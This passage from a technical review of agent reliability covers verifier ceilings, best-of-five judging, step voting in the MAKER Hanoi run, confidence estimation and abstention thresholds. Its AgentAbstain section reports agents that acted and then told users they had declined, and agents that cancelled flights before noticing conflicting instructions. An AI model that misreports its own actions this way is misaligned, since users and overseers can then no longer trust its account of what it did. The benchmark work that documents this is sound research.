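Iyengar repeated part of the analysis on 17 models and found that stronger models' wrong programs were more likely to pass the HumanEval tests. The share that passed rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This seems to contradict the finding that weaker models have more wrong programs among those accepted, but both can be true:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
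|---|---|---|
| Correct programs out of 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Wrong programs | 90 | 10 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 5 | 3 |
| Share of wrong programs that pass | 6% | 30% |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 33% | 3% |

In this made-up example, the strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes so few that nearly all of its programs that pass the tests are correct. The ceiling depends on the last row. The row above it matters to a developer who upgrades the model but keeps the old tests, because those tests will catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes.

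Retrying against a model judge has a similar limit. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of them were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Asking for nine verdicts instead of one therefore changed the final success rate by less than half a percentage point. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and nine verdicts raised the success rate by as much as 4.8 points.

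Automatic grading can hide the problem. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic with human grading and found that the automatic scores were too high regardless of how many solutions the model produced. A developer who uses the same automatic check to select answers and to report accuracy would not notice the ceiling.

Verifiers also reject correct work, which matters most when there are few attempts. In another of Iyengar's tests, a coding agent fixed 32.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt at each. When a model judge had to approve each fix, the rate fell to 25.1%, because the judge blocked some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt.

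### Picking the best of five

Picking avoids a fixed pass mark by comparing attempts with one another. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, tested this on agents that work for many steps. For each task on Terminal-Bench 2:

1. An agent makes five full attempts.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and older model than the ones it judges, reads the trajectories in pairs and scores both on a 20-level scale.
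3. It scores them separately on whether the work meets the requirements, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs show errors. It repeats each comparison eight times.
4. The harness averages the scores and delivers the attempt that did best across its comparisons.

The main innovation is how the harness calculates a score. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible one. Most systems keep only the most likely score, so two attempts often tie. Kwok and colleagues average all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which preserves small differences between the model's ratings of two attempts.

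One task asked for a faster version of a slow database query. A successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its results with those of the new query. A failed agent compared its query with results from an altered copy of the database. An ordinary judge with a five-level scale scored the two attempts equally in 88 of 100 trials and preferred the successful one in the other 12. The new method preferred the successful attempt in 77 trials and the failed one in 23.

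Picking raised scores on three agent benchmarks by two to five percentage points:

| Benchmark and agent | One attempt | Picked attempt | If every pick were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 79.4% | |
| SWE-bench Verified, one attempt each by three models | 76.1% (average) | 78.2% | 84.4% |
| MedAgentBench (medical records), Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.2% | 73.3% | |

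With GPT-5.5, the judge achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. On SWE-bench Verified, it achieved a quarter, and the result was only 1.4 points above the best of the three models alone.

These results don't show a weaker model overtaking a stronger one. In the same harness as Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.8% on one attempt. Opus was level with it on one attempt and 4.6 points ahead with five. In another harness, Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% on one attempt and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.2% with the best of five, but the gap doesn't isolate the gain from picking because the models differ. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.5% on one attempt in that harness, 2.7 points below GPT-5.3-Codex, which may have had some or all of that lead before picking.

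Judging adds to the cost of the five attempts. Each pair needs 24 judge calls (three criteria, each judged eight times), and comparing five attempts takes five to ten pairs, or 120 to 240 calls per task. The judge is a cheap model, but every call includes two long trajectories, so a competing method with the same total budget could make more than five attempts.

Larger gains are possible when the agent is less reliable. In another test on Terminal-Bench 2, Kwok and colleagues collected 20 attempts per task from agents that succeeded 53% of the time. Judging the attempts and picking one for each task raised the success rate to 67%. That was still well below GPT-5.5's rate with a single attempt, though GPT-5.5 ran in a different harness.

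A scoring method that beats an ordinary judge on one kind of task can do worse than one on another. Iyengar tested Weaver, a method that combines the scores of many judges. On mathematics problems, choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% when an ordinary judge accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, Weaver gave about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% for a single verdict from an ordinary judge.

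### Voting on every step

Voting on a final answer can't fix a long task if every attempt contains a mistake somewhere. The million-step system of Meyerson and colleagues, which they developed mainly at the technology company Cognizant and call MAKER, votes on each step instead:

1. The harness gives the model only what it needs for the next step and asks for that step alone.
2. It discards replies that are too long or in the wrong format.
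3. It keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
4. It carries out that answer and starts a new call for the next step.

To see how much this helps, suppose each vote goes to the right answer with probability p and otherwise to one particular wrong answer. A sequence with w wrong votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has w + k right votes, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w.

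Now swap every vote in the sequence. The wrong answer finishes k ahead, and the probability is (1 − p)^(w+k) × p^w. Dividing the first probability by the second gives (p / (1 − p))^k, whatever w is. Every sequence that the right answer wins has a mirror image that it loses, so these are also the overall odds in its favour. Written as a probability,

- chance that a step is right = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

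The chance of completing s steps without an error is this number to the power of s. With 90% accuracy per vote, the odds for one step are 9^k to 1. For 1,048,575 steps, this gives:

| Lead required (k) | Odds of getting one step right | Chance of no errors in 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59,049 to 1 | Almost zero |
| 6 | 531,441 to 1 | 14% |
| 7 | 4.8 million to 1 | 80% |
| 8 | 43 million to 1 | 98% |

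Reaching a lead of eight votes takes about ten votes per step on average. If the votes are independent, making ten times as many calls reduces the error rate from one in ten to one in 43 million. The required lead grows slowly with the length of the task, because each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds of a correct answer by nine.

Under the same formula, voting lowers accuracy when a wrong answer is more common than the right one, by as much as it raises accuracy in the reverse case. If the right answer gets 45% of the votes and one wrong answer gets 55%, requiring an eight-vote lead reduces the chance of getting the step right from 45% to 17%.

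### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks one at a time between three pegs, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The leading reasoning models of 2025 usually failed beyond five or six disks when they had to write out the whole solution at once.

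MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model that doesn't reason at length. Each call gave the model a strategy for the puzzle, the position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the new position. Its error rate was around one in 1,000. At that rate, the formula gives a 35% chance of a perfect run with a lead of two and a 99.9% chance with a lead of three. The system used a lead of three and made no errors.

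Nearly all steps needed only the first few votes, but one took 18 rounds. The model was evidently much less reliable on that step than on others, although nothing about the position explained why. Discarding suspicious replies helped with such cases. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Without this filtering, far more steps began with two wrong votes than would be expected if errors were independent.

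On this task, voting with a weaker model was also cheaper than using a stronger one. The researchers estimated that GPT-4.1 mini would cost thousands of dollars less than the other commercial models they considered. Some reasoning models would have cost more even if they had made no mistakes and needed only one call per step.

### Where step voting breaks down

Towers of Hanoi suits voting because no step is especially hard. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the same approach on Checkers Jumping, in which red and blue pieces on a single row have to swap sides. Even with voting on each step, OpenAI's o4-mini could not reliably solve puzzles with more than 11 pieces a side. The puzzle with 11 a side takes 143 moves, compared with a million in the Hanoi run.

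On Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step. On Checkers Jumping, the rate was close to zero on most steps but above 50% on a few. In the hardest positions, the model tended to leave out one piece from a long row of identical red pieces when it wrote out the new position. Because it usually made the same mistake, adding more votes did not correct it. The disks in Towers of Hanoi have different numbers, which makes this mistake less likely. Numbering the checkers might help too, but Pushkin and Abbé did not test it.

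Their experiment left out MAKER's rule for discarding suspicious replies. That rule might have removed some of the errors, but a short, correctly formatted reply with a missing piece could still pass it.

Steps with error rates above 50% were an obstacle for both models, appearing at 12 pieces a side for o4-mini and at 15 for the better model, GPT-5.2. The two models had trouble with largely different steps, so a vote that mixed their answers might get further than either model alone.

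Pushkin and Abbé's own solution was to give the model more context on hard steps. If the first votes disagree, their system has the model predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it. The system keeps only the predictions that match the moves already made, and takes a vote among them. With this method, o4-mini succeeded in 76% of runs with 13 pieces a side. But each run used about 7 million tokens to make 195 moves, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary step voting.

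### Less regular tasks

The Hanoi run depended on predefined steps and on short replies that a program could match exactly. An agent handling a refund has to decide its next step itself, and two good messages to the customer may have no sentence in common. Meyerson and colleagues also tried having models split up a task themselves and vote on how to do it. They call the early results promising, but they tested this on long multiplication, which also has exact answers.

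*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes step voting for business tasks and assumes that errors are independent because each call uses a different random seed. A new seed can change the model's reply, but it can't help if the model's most likely reply is wrong. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports that models often repeat a single wrong answer, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between repeated answers. Voting also helped little on Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task.

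A judge can replace the vote when answers don't match exactly. Kwok and colleagues had agents propose several actions at each step and used their scoring method to choose one. With nine proposals instead of one, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on τ-bench rose from 48.7% to 55.7%. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench. These gains are useful but far smaller than the voting formula would predict for independent errors, probably because the judge often fails to identify the right action and some steps have no good proposal.

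### Many cheap attempts or one expensive one?

With a fixed budget, the number of attempts a model can make can matter more than its best possible performance. Iyengar compared ways of spending a fixed budget on models from the Llama 3 and Gemma families, in which one attempt by the 70-billion-parameter Llama used about as much of the budget as eight by the 8-billion one. On mathematics problems, with a simulated verifier, a budget equal to four attempts by the small model was too small for even one by the large model, but it covered three small-model attempts plus the checking, which solved 36% of the problems. With large budgets, always using the strongest model was close to the best choice.

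On programming contest problems checked with real tests, always using the strongest model came within one percentage point of the best possible choice on average. Iyengar's planning method, which uses a small trial to decide which models to run and how often, came slightly closer, but the difference could have been due to chance. With that method, a 64-fold larger budget raised the success rate only from 2.9% to 15.3%. The tests rarely accepted a wrong program; the main obstacle was that most of the problems were too hard for any of the models.

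## Can an agent tell when it is likely to be wrong?

Checking or repeating every task is expensive, so it helps to know which ones an agent is likely to get wrong. Methods for estimating this range from asking the agent to state its confidence as a percentage to applying a classifier to the model's internal activity. Most do better than chance, but they are much better at recognising hard tasks than at recognising when a particular run is going wrong. The agent's stated confidence is often one of the weakest estimates.

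### Two kinds of doubt

Researchers call uncertainty *epistemic* if more knowledge would remove it, and *aleatoric* if it lies in the request or the world itself. An agent that is unsure whether a shop refunds sale items has epistemic uncertainty, which it can resolve by reading the policy. The uncertainty is aleatoric if a customer asks for a refund on "my last order" and the record shows two orders placed in the same minute. The agent can't be sure which one she means, and no amount of training would help.

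Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that a single confidence figure can't show whether the request is unclear, in which case the agent should ask a question, or a fact is missing, in which case it should look the fact up. An agent can also reduce its uncertainty by acting. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, give the example of a flight-booking agent that starts out unsure of the customer's dates and budget and asks about them. Low confidence early in a run therefore doesn't necessarily mean the run will fail.

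### How the estimates work

The simplest method is to ask. The harness tells the model to add a line such as "confidence: 85%" to each step.

Token probabilities can also be used to estimate confidence. The harness records the probability the model gave each token it wrote and takes their geometric mean. If a refund call has nine tokens with a probability of 0.99 and one with 0.5, the mean is 0.92, which hides the one doubtful token, perhaps the charge number. Wording also affects the result. A model may divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", so each answer looks doubtful even though they mean the same thing.

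Agreement among samples avoids the wording problem. The harness asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls in group i, then

- semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ)

Suppose a model is asked ten times when a botanist was born. If all ten answers are 1832, the entropy is 0. If seven are 1832 and three are 1823, it is 0.61, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. Taking ten samples at each of 50 steps requires 500 model calls. Repeating a whole run may be impossible, because an agent that issued a refund, for example, would issue it again.

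A model's internal states, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as it processes text, can also help predict failure. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded one layer's list at the end of each action. They then fitted a probe, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict whether the run would fail. They tested three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, in a crafting game and a simulated shop. In the two best cases, discrimination was 0.86 and 0.81 after the agent's first action, when its visible behaviour gave almost no indication of the outcome. One model's probe was near chance in the shop until after the second action. According to *Geometry of Divergence* (2026), internal states from a single answer can also be used to approximate semantic entropy without sampling several answers.

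Finally, developers can train a separate predictor on records of whole trajectories.

| Estimate | What it requires | Extra cost | Own training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's replies | One line of text per step | No |
| Token probabilities | Access that many commercial models don't give | Almost none | No |
| Agreement among samples | Repeated answers | Several times as many model calls | No |
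| Probe | Access to internal states | Small | Yes, on runs with known outcomes |
| Trajectory predictor | Records of whole runs, often with token probabilities | Small | Yes, on runs with known outcomes |

### Why confidence in steps is not confidence in the task

Suppose a task has two steps and the agent gets each right 80% of the time. In 100 runs, each step then fails 20 times. The number of successful runs depends on whether those failures coincide:

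| When the steps fail | Runs with both steps right |
|---|---|
| Always in the same runs | 80 |
| Independently | 64 |
| Never in the same run | 60 |

Even if an agent's confidence in each step is exactly right, that alone doesn't determine its chance of completing the task. The range of possible success rates widens as the number of steps grows. If each of twenty steps is right 95% of the time, all twenty could succeed in anywhere from 0% to 95% of runs. The rate would be 36% if errors were independent.

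Lin, Lan and colleagues measured how often agents got every step right in ALFWorld's household tasks, counting a step as right if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the accuracies of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of getting them all right, but the true figure was 62%. Over 50 steps, the product was 14% and the true figure was 27%. Multiplying underestimated the agent's reliability because errors tended to occur in the same runs.

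Multiplying stated confidences also compounds any overconfidence. In another experiment, a model answered chains of four unrelated questions. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and success rate, was 0.16 to 0.20 for single questions and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains.

### Stated confidence during long runs

An agent can also directly estimate its chance of completing the whole task. Lin, Lan and colleagues asked agents for this estimate at every step. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, with at most six steps per question. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B each attempted 134 household tasks in ALFWorld several times, with at most 50 steps per attempt.

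The researchers compared the agents' stated confidence with a formula that used only the step number. On ALFWorld, the formula had a discrimination score of 0.76 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama, while stated confidence scored 0.53 and 0.29, where 0.5 is chance. The step number is informative there because successful runs finish early, so an agent still working at step 40 will probably fail. Llama's score of 0.29 means its confidence tended to be higher in runs that failed.

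On HotpotQA, however, stated confidence ranked Gemini's runs better than the step number did, as the runs were so short that the step number did not predict success. Stated confidence was also slightly ahead for Qwen2.5-32B (0.59 to 0.56), but that difference could be due to chance.

In all four cases, confidence was too high near the end. The table shows stated confidence minus the actual success rate, in percentage points:

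| Model and task | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +30.1 | +83.2 |

Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 steps, but the others rest on more data.

An average over all steps can hide this pattern. Suppose an agent states 70% confidence in success at every step, but its runs succeed 85% of the time when measured from early steps and 55% when measured from late ones. With equal numbers of early and late steps, the agent looks perfectly calibrated on average. Something similar happened when the researchers adjusted Qwen2.5-32B's confidence to fit the pooled results. The overall calibration error fell from 0.125 to 0.028, but the overconfidence at late steps hardly changed.

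The same adjustment reduced Llama's calibration error almost to zero by replacing nearly every estimate with 11%, the average success rate across all steps. The adjusted estimates were correct on average but useless for identifying which runs were more likely to fail.

These experiments used mostly small open-weight models, and the one leading commercial model did only the short task. They show that stated confidence can fail badly on long runs, but they don't show how often it fails in the best current agents.

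### What stated confidence predicts

One reason for these failures may be that stated confidence measures something other than the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested eight models in two stages:

1. The model answered a question and stated its confidence, without knowing what would follow.
2. It saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

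Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Across 46 combinations of model, question set and wording, its discrimination averaged 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness. Token probabilities showed no such difference.

A gap like this could arise even if confidence measured nothing but correctness, because if a model answers whenever its confidence exceeds some threshold, its confidence will predict very well whether it answers. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for in the four models that answered without reasoning at length. The remainder still predicted whether a model would answer, with a median discrimination of 0.64, but was no better than chance at predicting correctness (0.49). Stated confidence therefore seems to include a tendency to commit to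 an answer that is separate from the evidence for that answer.

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's internal states from immediately after it answered. The probes predicted whether the model would later withhold its answer with a discrimination of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with only about 0.66. Shifting the internal states in the direction linked to stated confidence changed how often the model withheld its answer.

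Stated confidence still has some value, because every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones. It may also be the best available signal for reasoning models, since it predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of the seven comparisons with them. A reasoning model has usually settled on an answer before writing it, so the answer's token probabilities no longer reflect its earlier uncertainty.

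### Training a predictor on whole trajectories

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) trains a predictor on the whole run, because signs of trouble may appear at any point. The method records the probability of every token the agent wrote and summarises the run in 48 numbers. These describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, what it is at the start and end, and how long the run is. A logistic regression then converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability of success.

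The researchers tested the method on eight benchmarks covering factual questions, mathematics, science and GAIA's tool-based tasks, and used six models in all. The predictor improved on simpler estimates for all six. These are the results on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark and measure | Stated confidence | Token probabilities, last step | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA: calibration error | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
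| SimpleQA: discrimination | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| GPQA: calibration error | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| GPQA: discrimination | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam: calibration error | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Humanity's Last Exam: discrimination | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

On SimpleQA and GPQA, a standard correction that rescales the last step's token probabilities achieved most of the improvement in calibration without the predictor's 48 numbers, reducing the calibration error to 0.07 and 0.14, respectively. On Humanity's Last Exam, the correction left an error of 0.44, and the predictor had a far lower error. But the predictor's discrimination there was only 0.64, so it probably learned mainly that agents rarely succeed on the exam. Across the three benchmarks, its discrimination was 0.02 to 0.06 higher than that of the best simpler estimate.

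The predictor can be trained on as few as 100 to 400 runs, which helps because someone has to check whether each run succeeded. But it doesn't always transfer to other tasks. A predictor trained on SimpleQA did slightly better on HotpotQA than one trained on HotpotQA itself, but on GPQA its calibration error was 0.30, three times that of a predictor trained on GPQA. A predictor trained on seven benchmarks and tested on GAIA had a lower calibration error than one trained on GAIA (0.12 versus 0.14) but was worse at separating successes from failures (0.65 versus 0.69).

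### Hard tasks or bad runs?

A predictor can score well without learning anything about the run in progress. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each. It succeeded nine times on the easy task and once on the hard one. A predictor that gives every run of the easy task a 10% chance of failure and every run of the hard task a 90% chance has a discrimination of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either task, its discrimination is 0.5, because it gives every run the same estimate.

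On large benchmarks, almost every success–failure pair comes from two different tasks. To find out what predictors learn about a particular run, the researchers compared successes and failures of the same model on the same task. In about 80,000 runs by three Llama models, a predictor that read the trajectory had discrimination of 0.52 after two turns, 0.54 after five and 0.65 after twenty, where 0.5 is chance. In 67,000 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, discrimination stayed at about 0.5 throughout the first twenty turns. Early probes on internal states were also close to chance.

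On LiveClawBench, a set of 134 tasks, a model's failure rate in its other attempts at a task distinguished failed runs from successful ones better than a predictor that read the current trajectory. Over all runs, the failure rate had a discrimination of 0.89, compared with 0.73 for the trajectory predictor and 0.92 for the two combined.

The scores reported by Ruan and colleagues and by Zhang, Xiong and Wu also combine results from different tasks, so much of each score may come from recognising which tasks are difficult. That is still useful for deciding which tasks to give an agent, but much less so for deciding whether a particular refund is about to go wrong.

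### When an agent repeats the same mistake

Companies that use a commercial model often can't see its token probabilities, so they may judge its confidence by how often its sampled answers agree. Like voting, this fails if the model keeps making the same mistake.

Zhao, Pandey and Misra found that two versions of a commercial model produced an identical tool call in 94% to 96% of repeated samples. For these models, agreement among five samples had a discrimination (ability to separate correct calls from wrong ones) of only 0.57 to 0.62. Discrimination was much higher, at 0.76 to 0.81, for two open-weight models whose calls varied more.

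Their alternative, Proxy Confidence, uses the token probabilities of a second, usually smaller, open-weight model. This model reads the same conversation, tool descriptions and proposed call as the agent. It doesn't write a call of its own, but calculates how probable the agent's call is. One of its scores compares the probability of each value in the call with and without the customer's request:

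- score = ln(probability with the request) − ln(probability without it)

Suppose the second model gives "C2" a probability of 0.8 after reading the request and 0.1 without it. The score is 2.08, so the request strongly supports that value. If "USD" has a probability of 0.99 with the request and 0.95 without it, its score is only 0.04, because "USD" was likely even without the request. On the two repetitive models, this method had a discrimination of 0.72 to 0.77.

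Another score is the probability that the second model assigns to "yes" when asked whether the call is correct. This score works better than comparing values when the whole action is wrong, but worse when a single argument is wrong. On 139 solutions to programming problems, a large open-weight model's yes-or-no score had a discrimination of 0.83, compared with 0.60 for the agent's stated confidence. Across five other datasets, the advantage was typically only about 0.02.

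Asking a model to state its confidence as a number seems to lose information. When the researchers used the probability a model assigned to "yes" instead of asking the same model for a score from 0 to 100, discrimination rose by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets.

The method adds about 0.12 to 0.16 seconds per call, and the second model can run at the same time as the tool. The method can judge a call only from information in the conversation, so it won't detect a wrong fact that nothing there contradicts. It can also give a correct value a lower probability than a wrong one, for example when most customers want the default option and this one doesn't. Developers therefore need some calls with known outcomes to learn how to interpret the scores.

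### What improves with the model and what needs training

The Princeton study found that newer models are generally better calibrated. However, more accurate models are not always better calibrated. On the same HotpotQA questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded more often than Qwen2.5-32B (72% to 66%), but its calibration error was twice as large.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which larger models were no better at judging which questions they could solve without additional training for the task. Before answering a question, each model had to decide whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger model. The researchers scored these decisions from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to questions the model could and couldn't solve. On mathematics, Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and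 0.51.

The researchers had each model attempt every question five times to find out which ones it could solve, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct decisions. This raised scores substantially, to between 0.75 and 0.80, without making the models worse at solving problems. It helped less on science questions, where scores were 0.57 to 0.67. Training the models to reproduce the right decision was riskier, and left the smallest one with about a tenth of its original ability to solve mathematics problems.

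For the 4-billion-parameter model, agreement among five answers scored 0.78 without training, almost as high as the trained model's 0.80. Training mainly helped by letting the model decide before doing the work, using about 150 tokens instead of five full answers.

Proxy Confidence compared second models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The raw probabilities they gave to the values in a call were equally informative. The larger model's yes-or-no score was better in six of nine comparisons, probably because judging a whole call requires more ability than recognising an unlikely value.

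Probes and trajectory predictors still need training when base models improve. A probe reads the internal states of one model, so developers who replace that model must collect new runs with known outcomes and refit the probe. Ruan and colleagues say the same is necessary when an agent's tasks change.

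## Do agents make fewer errors when they can stop or ask for help?

A confidence estimate reduces errors only if the agent or its harness acts on it. When confidence is low, either one can decline the task, pass it to a person or a stronger model, or ask the user a question. All three can avoid an error, but only a handover or a question can also get the task done. Models often make this choice badly on their own, and a simple confidence threshold in the harness can do better.

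### When to act

Suppose a correct refund is worth B, a wrong one costs C, and declining is worth nothing. If the agent is right with probability p, acting is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average. This is above zero when

- p > C / (B + C)

If an error does nine times as much harm as a success does good, the agent should act only when its chance of success is above 90%. If the harm and good are equal, the threshold is 50%.

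A handover adds another option. Let q be the chance that whoever takes over gets the task right, and H the cost of handing over. Handing over is worth qB − (1 − q)C − H, so it is better than acting unless

- p > q − H / (B + C)

If B = 1, C = 9, the person is right 98% of the time and the penalty for handing over is 0.5, the threshold is 93%. If that penalty were above 0.8, declining outright would be better than handing over, and the threshold would return to 90%.

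Both formulas need the agent's actual chance of success. An overconfident agent that uses its stated confidence instead will act too often.

### Trading coverage for accuracy

Suppose an agent handles ten refunds with confidence levels of 99%, 98%, 97%, 96%, 94%, 92%, 88%, 80%, 70% and 55%, and gets the ones at 94%, 80% and 55% wrong. The last column uses B = 1 and C = 9.

| Agent acts when confidence is | Refunds handled | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Total value |
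|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At any level | 10 | 7 | 3 | 70% | −20 |
| Above 75% | 8 | 6 | 2 | 75% | −12 |
| Above 90% | 6 | 5 | 1 | 83% | −4 |
| Above 95% | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% | +4 |

At the highest threshold, the agent makes no errors but completes three fewer correct refunds. The 90% threshold still loses value because the agent is overconfident. Its confidence on those six refunds averages 96%, but it gets only five right.

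The outcome of the other six refunds depends on who takes over. A person who is right 98% of the time would bring the total to about 9.9 correct refunds. A second agent that makes exactly the same mistakes as the first would bring it back to seven, with three errors.

Two agents' error rates are therefore comparable only at the same coverage. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. These figures don't show which model is better at knowing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

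### Models that ignore the stakes

In principle, a model could apply the threshold itself if the prompt stated the penalty for an error. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points. A correct answer earned one point and abstaining earned none, so at a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% confident. The models still answered almost every question, including very hard ones, and telling them to base the decision on their confidence made little difference.

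The researchers then applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence themselves, instead of leaving the decision to the model. They tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, scaling the scores so that a wrong answer loses about one point. GPT-5-mini's average improved from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. All ten models improved but still scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. The rule was right, but it didn't work properly because the models' stated confidence was too high.

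### Agents that should have stopped

An agent can do harm before it detects that it should decline. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. An agent can complete one task in each pair as requested. The other differs in a single detail that should make the agent refuse or ask, such as a missing recipient or two conflicting records. An agent passes a pair only if it acts on the first task and stops on the second, so always acting and always refusing both score zero.

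On average, the 17 models did the right thing on 80.6% of the tasks where they should have acted and 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the most pairs, at 59.5%. That figure looks low partly because a model must get both tasks right to pass a pair. Gemini acted correctly 90.5% of the time and stopped correctly 65.4%. Claude Opus 4.7, which passed 59.4% of pairs, was the only model better at stopping (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

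Agents often failed to stop even when they had the information they needed. When the problem emerged only during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool result had revealed it. Agents were no more careful when the task would change a record. They stopped correctly on 58.5% of those tasks and on 61.8% of tasks that only required a report.

In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it acted and then told the user that it had declined. On one task, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, by which point abstaining could not undo the cancellation.

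### Setting a threshold from past cases

If stated confidence is unreliable, a developer can find out from past cases how often the agent is wrong at each level. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, turn this into a guarantee on the error rate among accepted answers:

1. Run the model on past cases with known answers, and record its uncertainty and whether it was right.
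2. For each possible threshold, count the answers it would accept and the errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the true error rate, to allow for luck in the sample.
4. Choose the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this limit at or below the target.

Suppose a developer wants 95% certainty that the error rate is no more than 5%. A threshold that accepts 200 answers with six errors has an observed error rate of 3%, but its upper limit is about 5.8%, so it fails. With 30 errors in 1,000 accepted answers, the observed rate is the same but the upper limit is about 4.0%, so the threshold passes. Even with no errors, a threshold needs at least 59 accepted answers to pass. These figures apply when the developer tests only one threshold. Testing many makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so the proof requires a stricter limit for each.

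The guarantee does not depend on well-calibrated confidence, but poor estimates reduce coverage. Dong and Shinnou tested seven fairly small open-weight models, using agreement among ten sampled answers as the measure of uncertainty. Here are three of them on multiple-choice questions that require common sense, with 100 random splits of the data into past and new cases:

| Model | Error rate on all questions | Share answered at a 10% target | Share answered at a 5% target |
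|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 87% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.9% | 62% | 18% (no threshold passed in 34 splits) |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 13% | 4% (no threshold passed in 86 splits) |

Average error rates on the new questions were below the target in nearly every case. But the researchers tried every observed uncertainty score as a threshold without applying the stricter limit, so the proof does not strictly cover these results.

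The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same mix as past ones and that the model and its settings stay the same. A shop that changes its refund policy, starts a sale or upgrades the model breaks this assumption and then needs new cases with known outcomes.

Long tasks make those cases harder to collect. Lin, Lan and colleagues found that errors tend to occur in the same runs, so 1,000 steps from 50 runs are not 1,000 independent cases. A developer could treat each whole run as one case, but would need at least 59 successful runs to certify a 5% error rate.

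The guarantee also covers only the average error rate over accepted cases. An agent could meet a 5% error target overall while getting a much larger share of its most expensive refunds wrong.

### Handing over to a stronger model

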